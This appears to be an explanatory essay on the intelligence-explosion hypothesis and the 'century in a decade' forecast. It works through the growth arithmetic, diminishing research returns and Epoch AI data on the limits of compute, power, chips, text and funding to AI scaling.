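# The intelligence explosion and continued AI scaling without a coordinated slowdown

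## What is being claimed when people speak of an intelligence explosion and a century in a decade?

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up AI research so much that years of advances arrive within months or less. The idea is more than sixty years old, but it has come back into debate because AI companies now give much of their own research work to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

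People usually make a second claim alongside the first, which is that if AI can do the work of researchers in most fields, technology as a whole might advance in ten years by as much as it would otherwise advance in a hundred. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this "a century in a decade" and argue that it is more likely than not if AI development continues as it is going.

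"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the speed by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the pace. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba. The paper's concern is that the people in this story still think, argue and sleep at the normal rate.

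MacAskill and Moorhouse formally define a century in a decade as ten years in which total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows as much as it otherwise would in a hundred. They assume that the number of researchers would have kept growing by about 4 percent a year, as it did over the past century, and that this would have raised productivity by 1.25 percent a year. Over a hundred years, that multiplies productivity by about three and a half. Reaching the same level in ten years requires growth of roughly 13 percent a year.

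The definition is looser than it first appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still count a decade as a century's worth of progress if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy biology advanced far enough. It is hard to see how such a decade would multiply an economy's productivity by three and a half. Two people who both accept the phrase may therefore expect different things from the decade, such as new drugs and power plants, or theorems and software. The decade begins when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking work that human researchers do, rather than on a set date. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely to happen within two decades of 2025, and possibly much sooner.

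### More computing, better algorithms, more copies

Both claims rest on scaling, which means making AI more capable by putting more resources into it. Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers as the model processes enormous amounts of data. Using more chips for longer generally produces a better model. Researchers also find better algorithms, which reach the same ability with less computing. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a developer with twice the computing and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated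 questions about law, history and biology.

A finished model is also a file, and a company can run as many copies of it as it has chips for. The price of running a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) in late 2022. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about four cents per million.

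Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about twenty million AI researchers, though they allow a factor of ten in either direction. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate starts from the roughly ten trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day and divides them by the half a million or so that models produced on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. It assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than present ones, which are not yet experts.

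### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1959 the statistician Irving John Good described a mechanism for this, which he named an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control,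 a condition Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the conclusion does not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process has to wait for an input the machine cannot supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which the first generation of automated researchers doubles the performance of the next, but the second generation manages an improvement of only 1.5 times. If the gain kept halving like that, performance would level off just below five times its starting point. There would be no explosion, even though every machine would design a better one, as Good required.

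Good imagined a single machine of overwhelming ability, and later writers often imagined a single program. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, used "intelligence explosion" to mean a program improving itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The version now under discussion involves the work of a whole AI company. Such a company develops a model by testing ideas in experiments, writing code, assembling data and then carrying out a training run that can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems taking over a growing share of these jobs, which enlarges the company's effective workforce. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again, without any program having to rewrite itself. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction,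 but they allow that AI-designed hardware could also drive an explosion.

This newer picture is easier to believe than Good's because the process can start before any machine surpasses every human at everything. AI systems need only be good at AI research, and they can begin with part of it. The picture is also easier to doubt, because AI research also requires chips, data and time for experiments to run, and adding more automated researchers does not by itself provide any of them.

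### Three explosions

An intelligence explosion starts inside AI companies. A technology explosion is a large and sustained increase in the speed of invention across society. An industrial explosion is a similar increase in physical production, as robots and AI build factories, power plants, chips and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the three to follow one another, but the sequence could stop after any of them.

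AI could advance rapidly without speeding up the rest of technology. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems generally superior to humans might not speed up technology much, since experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and new products must comply with regulation. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the acceleration could stay within AI research. They separate the narrow capabilities that help AI systems find better algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy, and the feedback inside AI research needs only the narrow ones. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI may improve at that kind of work long before it improves at work whose results are slow or hard to judge.

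A technology explosion could likewise produce designs faster than anyone could build them. As long as people must assemble the machines, adding more machines brings diminishing gains, because human labour eventually limits output. An industrial explosion therefore needs robots that can cheaply replace nearly all skilled manual work. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of existing robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect rapid improvement but a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable generation.

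Technological progress could also speed up enormously without a sudden acceleration in AI first. This could happen if AI progress kept a steady pace until AI systems could do most research.

### One name, several meanings

Whether that last case counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Chan and colleagues would exclude it, because they reserve the term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it more broadly, for AI systems overtaking the smartest humans, then larger groups of them, and spreading through the economy in billions of copies, whether or not progress speeds up along the way. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about a third version, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the feedback makes technological progress more than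 ten times faster within five years. Their question combines the intelligence explosion with the technology explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues use the strictest definition, which requires AI capabilities to go to infinity in finite time. If capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical system can do this, because chips have limited speed and some problems can't be solved until others have been. Even a burst in which AI advanced ten times as fast for two years and then levelled off would not qualify, though it plainly would under Chan and colleagues' definition.

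For most of their analysis, Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more modest notion, self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software-driven explosion as they define it. It is not sufficient, because progress that sped up by 2 percent a year would be accelerating but would not compress years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues' definition has the advantage of describing something observable, though they admit that nobody has yet settled how to measure it precisely.

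People use "recursive self-improvement" even less consistently. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s, and may have coined it, while extending Good's argument. Two of the economists behind the Cunningham paper compare current uses of the phrase in a note on the website of METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Nathan Lambert applies it only if the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that improves with full autonomy.

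The loosest of these meanings covers almost anything. When Xerox brought out its 914 photocopier in 1959, it saved researchers trips to the library, and Xerox's own engineers could work a little faster on the next photocopier. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this as an example of a real feedback loop that died out almost instantly. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore refer to a revolutionary change or to an effect as small and brief as the photocopier's. Full autonomy would not settle which, because a fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns.

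### The default path and the chain of claims

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century in a decade is likely if people "keep scaling AI without collectively agreeing to slow down", which they call the default path. The word "default" can mislead, because the path is a condition of their forecast, and someone can accept the forecast while doubting that the world will stay on the path. Neither a binding treaty next year nor an electricity shortage that ended scaling early would prove them wrong. If one company paused alone, the world would still be on the path, because its competitors would carry on.

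Spelled out, the reasoning has five links:

1. Developers keep scaling their AI systems.
2. AI systems become able to substitute for human researchers, and a good part of them go to work on research.
3. AI progress then speeds up, or at least does not slow down too far.
4. The new research labour speeds up other fields of technology.
5. No agreement among companies or states slows the process.

An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, requires the second link, at least for AI research, and the strong form of the third, but not the fourth. A century in a decade requires the fourth link and only the weak form of the third, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that their claim does not depend on a self-improvement loop. They put the odds that such a loop would accelerate progress at roughly even. Their conservative scenario has no loop, and training runs stop growing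 when AI matches human researchers. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year in that scenario, while their model requires total research effort only to double each year. A loop would make the century of progress come sooner and accelerate more sharply, and it could keep AI improving after the supply of chips and power ran out.

So even a sound argument that AI cannot speed up its own development would not refute the larger claim. The weak form of the third link is still a substantive assumption. In the conservative scenario, algorithms improve by a factor of two and a half each year for a decade with no growth in training compute, but Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute. The scenario is also conservative only about what happens after AI matches human researchers, and it assumes the second link.

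## Where does the figure of a century in a decade come from?

The figure comes from comparing two growth rates. The human research workforce grows by about 4 percent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does very little of the world's research, but once AI does about as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI effort.

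Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work in a year and AI systems do one. A year later, humans do 104 units and AI does 25, so the total rises from 101 to 129. After another year, humans do 108 and AI does 625, so the total is 733. AI's work grew 25-fold in both years, but it began the first year too small to add much to the total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then work out how much extra research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years and compare that with what AI could supply even after its growth had slowed.

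### How AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year

The estimate uses the paper's inputs from March 2025, not today's values. The computing used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. Together, these multiplied effective training compute by more than ten each year. Improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer, added perhaps another factor of three.

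MacAskill and Moorhouse use two other rates to estimate how many AI researchers could work at once. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing available for running models (inference compute) was growing about 2.5-fold. A company that used both gains to run more copies could run 25 times as many each year as the year before. This leaves out the threefold gain from later improvements, which would raise the figure to 75. It also leaves out the option of running fewer but more capable models, which would often be a better use of the same chips.

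Some of these inputs are rough. The paper's footnotes give a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for the growth of training compute between 2022 and 2024. The inference figure is based largely on the computing power of Nvidia's chips and does not count Google's. The threefold gain after training is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold fall in running costs with the price history of language models and a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote they give a less favourable rule for language models, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. By that rule, the training trends would cut running costs a little under fourfold a year, and the AI workforce would grow about ninefold instead of 25-fold. The price history still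 supports the faster rate, though it covers less than three years.

### Ceilings and slower scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that these trends last. They expect training runs to grow by another factor of 10,000 before running into limits on electricity and other inputs, probably within a decade. They allow for algorithms becoming 1,000 times more efficient over the same period, and for inference compute growing 10,000-fold.

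MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate their allowance for algorithms from past progress. Each tenfold increase in training compute had come with roughly a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency, so four more tenfold increases would bring a gain of about 835-fold, which they round up. They think the real limit is much further away, because a future model trained with 10^29 operations would have used about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood, and brains are probably not the most efficient learners possible.

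They use these ceilings for the decade after 2025, but the century in a decade would begin later, when AI research effort matches human effort. The table gives the yearly growth rates for that period in their conservative and aggressive scenarios.

| | Rates in early 2025 | Decade from 2025, no feedback loop | Decade after parity, conservative | Decade after parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
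| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | no growth | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 25-fold | 12-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total increase in effort over ten years | | 100 billion-fold | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Only the aggressive one of the two scenarios after parity includes a feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse at one point give the increase in the conservative scenario as ten billion-fold, but the rates in their table multiply to ten million-fold.

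### Why more researchers bring less than proportional progress

A ten-million-fold increase in research effort does not mean ten million times as much progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) splits economic growth into the number of researchers and the growth each one produces. It estimates the number of US researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. Each researcher therefore produces about one forty-first as much growth as before. To keep the economy growing at a constant rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years.

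Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, in medicine and in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined. But by one measure, cotton research became more productive, and cancer research became easier for about a decade after 1975 before it became harder. Clancy compares these results with those of other papers and reaches the qualified conclusion of his title, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

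MacAskill and Moorhouse put the pattern into an equation that economists commonly use:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues, so each doubling of technology makes the same researchers about a fifth as productive. The exponent λ measures how much researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. They set it at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. These values give the 1.25 percent yearly productivity growth they use to define a century's progress.

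### How much research a century takes

Research effort that grows by 4 percent a year multiplies about 50-fold in a century. To reach the same multiple in ten years, it has to grow by about 48 percent a year. That rate is enough for a century in a decade only if research is already running at ten times its normal pace when the decade begins.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Second World War then lasts about seven months, and the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. They also suggest imagining the century at its usual speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

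The workforce has to start the decade with a jump in size because a century of progress takes a century's worth of work. A workforce that grows 50-fold in ten years instead of a hundred puts in only a tenth of the researcher-years, so it would have to be ten times as large at every stage to make up the difference. Because some work is duplicated, the equation raises that factor to about 21.5. The workforce then grows 50-fold from this larger starting size, so research effort has to end the decade about 1,080 times as large as it was before the jump.

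MacAskill and Moorhouse get 620 because they use growth of 40 percent a year, which is ten times 4 percent without compounding. Later they use a rounder figure of 1,000. Since no workforce grows 21.5-fold all at once, they also calculate that steady growth would give the same result if effort roughly doubled every year.

This requirement tests the argument better than a comparison MacAskill and Moorhouse use more prominently, that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort. They get 600 by dividing AI effort's yearly growth of 2,400 percent by human effort's 4 percent. Measured in doublings, AI effort grows about 80 times as fast. They add that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. That is true, but growth of 24 percent a year would multiply effort less than ninefold in a decade, and a century of progress needs about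 a thousandfold increase.

Research also takes laboratories, materials and people to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking accounts for 70 percent of research effort, roughly labour's share of American research spending, and that the physical part does not grow at all. They therefore raise the requirement tenfold, to 10,000. Their formula gives about 20,000 if growth compounds, but both numbers are far below the ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario.

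Without the physical limits, they calculate that the conservative scenario would raise the level of technology about 50-fold, which would normally take more than 300 years. Diminishing returns are severe in this model, since multiplying effort by ten million raises the level of technology only 50-fold. But the increase in effort is so large that a century of progress is still possible.

### The shape of the equation matters more than its numbers

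The conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the numbers. If duplication is much worse, with λ at 0.5 instead of 0.75, the requirement rises to about 5,000-fold, or about 200,000-fold with the allowance for physical inputs. The conservative scenario still supplies 50 times that.

A different equation can change the answer, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give one in a footnote, based on a point from the economist Phil Trammell. A growing AI workforce might divide up the tasks that can be done in parallel, then mostly wait for experiments that must run in sequence. In that case, each tenfold increase in researchers would add a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase would raise productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, a little above the 15 percent that counts as tenfold speed.

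However, effort would reach that level only at the end of the decade. If it rises at a steady rate, productivity growth averages between 10 and 11 percent, and the decade produces about 70 years of progress instead of 100. The alternative equation also leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which would lower this figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that on this model the case "no longer seems clear". The aggressive scenario would still produce more than a century of progress, though that estimate leaves out the same effect.

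The historical record cannot show which equation is right. Bloom and colleagues' evidence for the whole economy covers a 23-fold increase in research effort over about 85 years, and an equation that fits it may fail for a ten-million-fold increase over ten years. They also expect more duplication when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually. If so, a λ that fits the past century is probably too high for a century compressed into a decade.

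### Can AI labour be counted in human researchers?

The calculation treats AI systems as additional researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI and human research effort as equal when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. That definition is sensible, but the 25-fold growth rate measures the number of copies of a model, not what they contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that contribution rises with the number of copies, and acknowledge that there is room for disagreement.

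The hours of human work an AI system replaces are a poor measure of its contribution when nobody would have paid for most of those hours. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. They estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year. The world's research workforce, which they put at about ten million people, would take 15 years to work that long at 2,000 hours a year each. AlphaFold helped biologists a great deal, but it did not bring anything like 15 years of progress across all of science.

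In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from this that counting copies understates AI's potential, since one much better researcher may be worth more than a crowd. But by the same reasoning, if AI systems remain slightly worse than the best scientists at choosing what to work on, even a very large number of them might not make up for the difference.

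MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the worry that larger workforces bring diminishing returns. They cite research by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to falling average ability, because the most talented people go into research first. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI. But this argument doesn't address real duplication, which could be worse among copies of one model if they tend to have the same ideas.

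### Does growth before parity continue after it?

The growth rates describe AI systems that had not yet matched human researchers. For example, the fall in running costs applies to abilities that models had by late 2022. Expert research ability might become cheaper just as quickly once AI systems have it, but there was no record of this in 2025.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with the conservative scenario, in which growth is fivefold a year rather than 25-fold. They argue that even less than half that growth would be enough. They add that AI systems need not spend most of their time on research, although the calculation assumes that the share stays constant.

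The scenario's assumption about algorithms is less cautious. Their efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year without any growth in training compute, a 10,000-fold gain over ten years. For the decade from 2025, when training compute is still growing, MacAskill and Moorhouse project that efficiency only doubles each year, a 1,000-fold gain. They derived this lower rate by assuming that efficiency rises in step with training compute. On that assumption, efficiency would stop improving when training compute stopped growing. Research effort would then increase only through growth in inference compute, which multiplies it about 1,000-fold in ten years. This is close to the basic requirement but well short of the 10,000-fold increase that allows for physical inputs.

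Efficiency would probably not stop improving completely, because AI systems would by then be doing a great deal of research on algorithms. But a much smaller gain than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume could greatly reduce the margin by which research effort exceeds the requirement. Under the less favourable rule for running costs, their 10,000-fold gain in algorithms increases the number of AI researchers only 100-fold. Research effort would then grow 100,000-fold over the decade, which exceeds the requirement by a factor of between five and ten instead of a thousand.

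In the current online version of the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse are more careful about scaling than in the original. They add that returns to scaling "might very plausibly" diminish markedly, and that gains from training models to reason must eventually slow too. They also now expect AI to match the best human researchers within "the coming decade or two" instead of "the coming years".

Reaching parity also takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with AI equivalent to 100,000 expert human researchers, or 1 percent of the human research workforce. At fivefold growth a year, AI takes nearly three years to reach parity at ten million, and total research effort grows slowly for most of that time.

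### How would anyone measure a century of progress?

MacAskill and Moorhouse formally measure progress by total factor productivity, but their informal account of the past century covers much more, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, decolonisation and existentialism. They use "technological progress" as shorthand for all advances in technology, science and ideas, and productivity statistics capture little of that.

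The statistics also miss things people would ordinarily call technological progress. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020) points out that GDP may not reflect the benefits of free internet services. If so, Bloom and colleagues may have overstated how much harder research has become, and MacAskill and Moorhouse may be using too high a value for β.

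Measuring progress in percentages is also a choice. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A comment on the paper in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If productivity rises from 100 to 110 and then to 120, the second gain is smaller in percentage terms but the same in absolute terms. Repeating a century of progress measured in percentages therefore takes a larger absolute gain each time, and in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation AI would have to produce the next, larger one.

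Very uneven progress would also make the average harder to interpret. MacAskill and Moorhouse would let mathematics and computing make up for slower fields, but they add in a footnote that an industry shrinks as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive and people do not want much more of what it makes. This happened to American farming, which now accounts for less than 1 percent of GDP. If AI made software and mathematical results almost free, those fields could likewise count for less in the average just as they were advancing fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that physical growth is easier to measure than GDP, but counting factories and robots would reveal little about a decade of progress in theory and software.

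Productivity would also take time to respond to new ideas. Conversable Economist suggests that researchers may still be finding plenty of ideas that businesses are slow to turn into products and adopt. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years between the rise in AI research effort and the resulting technology, but argue that this would delay the century in a decade without preventing it.

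## How long can AI scaling continue if nobody decides to slow it?

AI scaling can probably continue at roughly its present pace for a few more years. There will probably be enough electricity and chips until about 2030, but training text might run short a little sooner. Money and construction time could also slow scaling, because each increase costs more and takes longer to build. If computing power grows more slowly, algorithms might also improve more slowly, which would make the effect on AI progress much larger.

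### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cunningham and colleagues point out that data on training runs since 2024 are scarce, so outsiders cannot be sure the trend has held.

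The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had as much computing power as more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

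The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while. Companies can train for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Without longer runs, training compute would have grown a little under threefold a year, and Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Companies can also move chips from experiments to training, since OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. Or they can buy a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Using all of it would give them a one-time increase of three to five times.

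Spending has kept up so far. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception, and note that outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending.

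Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. The usual figure of threefold a year covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For the whole process, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with a confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* gives about sixfold, and a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives tenfold. The higher figure in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* is for matching an ability that another model has already shown, which is easier than reaching it first.

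If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency raises effective compute 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gain raises it 50-fold.

### What the growth has bought

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI finds that scores rise by only 6 points a year among models without such training. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

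An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dates the change to April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. So capabilities improved faster after 2024 even though the supply of new chips was growing more slowly than in 2023. Better training methods probably explain much of the speedup. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the index in November 2026 to estimate uncertainty better, so later scores may not be exactly comparable with these.

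METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

The latest values are hard to interpret because the best models are near the limit of what the test can measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. A statistical correction in March 2026 had already lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent.

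Kwa and colleagues note that long-range forecasts depend much more on how quickly the time horizon doubles than on errors in its measured length. A 20 percent error in length moves a forecast by a third of a doubling, or about a month at the recent pace of one doubling every 89 days. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours would take ten months at that pace, but two years if the horizon doubled every seven months.

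### Electricity, chips and text

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (Epoch AI, 2024) concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations will likely be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach this size in 2029.

Electricity could be the first limit on a training run at a single site. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated that one site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that a network of data centres could draw 2 to 45. In later work with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. All the AI data centres in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts when Epoch AI published *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

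The largest AI data center sites have a capacity of about 1 gigawatt, and that maximum has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in about two years. Companies would then have to spread training over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The limit on a single site therefore seems more likely to complicate scaling than to stop it.

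The tightest constraints on chip production are advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could supply between 20 million and 400 million H100 equivalents for a single training run, enough for between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 operations. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach the lower figure in late 2028 and the higher one in 2031.

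How long the supply of human text will last is harder to assess, because it depends on how models use it. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, but much of it is poor quality. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that text will run short sooner than people used to think, because many new models are "sparse", meaning they use only a small part of their network for each word. Such a model may learn best from about 240 tokens of text for each parameter in use, rather than the 20 suggested by an older rule. Training one with 4 × 10^27 operations, roughly the size the trend implies for 2026, would then take 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of web pages, holds about 240 trillion tokens before filtering.

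Repeating text up to about five times does little harm, so 240 trillion tokens could be about as useful as 1,200 trillion. Because the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of computing, this would support a run about nine times as large, which the trend would reach in 2027 or 2028. Text is therefore the earliest of these limits, but also the easiest to get around. Developers can train on images and video, and they increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results instead of from human writing.

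### Money and construction time

A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses figures like these to estimate that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

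Longer lead times also make investors wait longer to find out whether an investment has paid off. Epoch AI argues that investors will usually want to see the returns from one expansion before paying for another ten times as large. In 2025 OpenAI's computing was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

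The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the rate Epoch AI started from. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might lengthen much less than it estimated, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the longest delays arise at around $300 billion, when companies would need new chip factories. At its present growth rate, Anthropic's yearly spending would pass that level in early 2028, so that part of the argument has not yet been tested.

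Funding could also limit scaling at about the same time. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If that share doubled every year, it would exceed a fifth of GDP by 2030. Either AI would have to make the economy much larger before then, or investment would have to grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "running out of GDP".

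AI spending is already straining the finances of the companies that build most of the data centres. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow within months, forcing them to draw on savings or raise outside money. But in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

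Local opposition can also slow construction, even without a national or international policy to slow AI. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance, according to The Economist, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI on balance expects exponential growth to continue until 2030. It considers a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

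### A slowdown without an agreement

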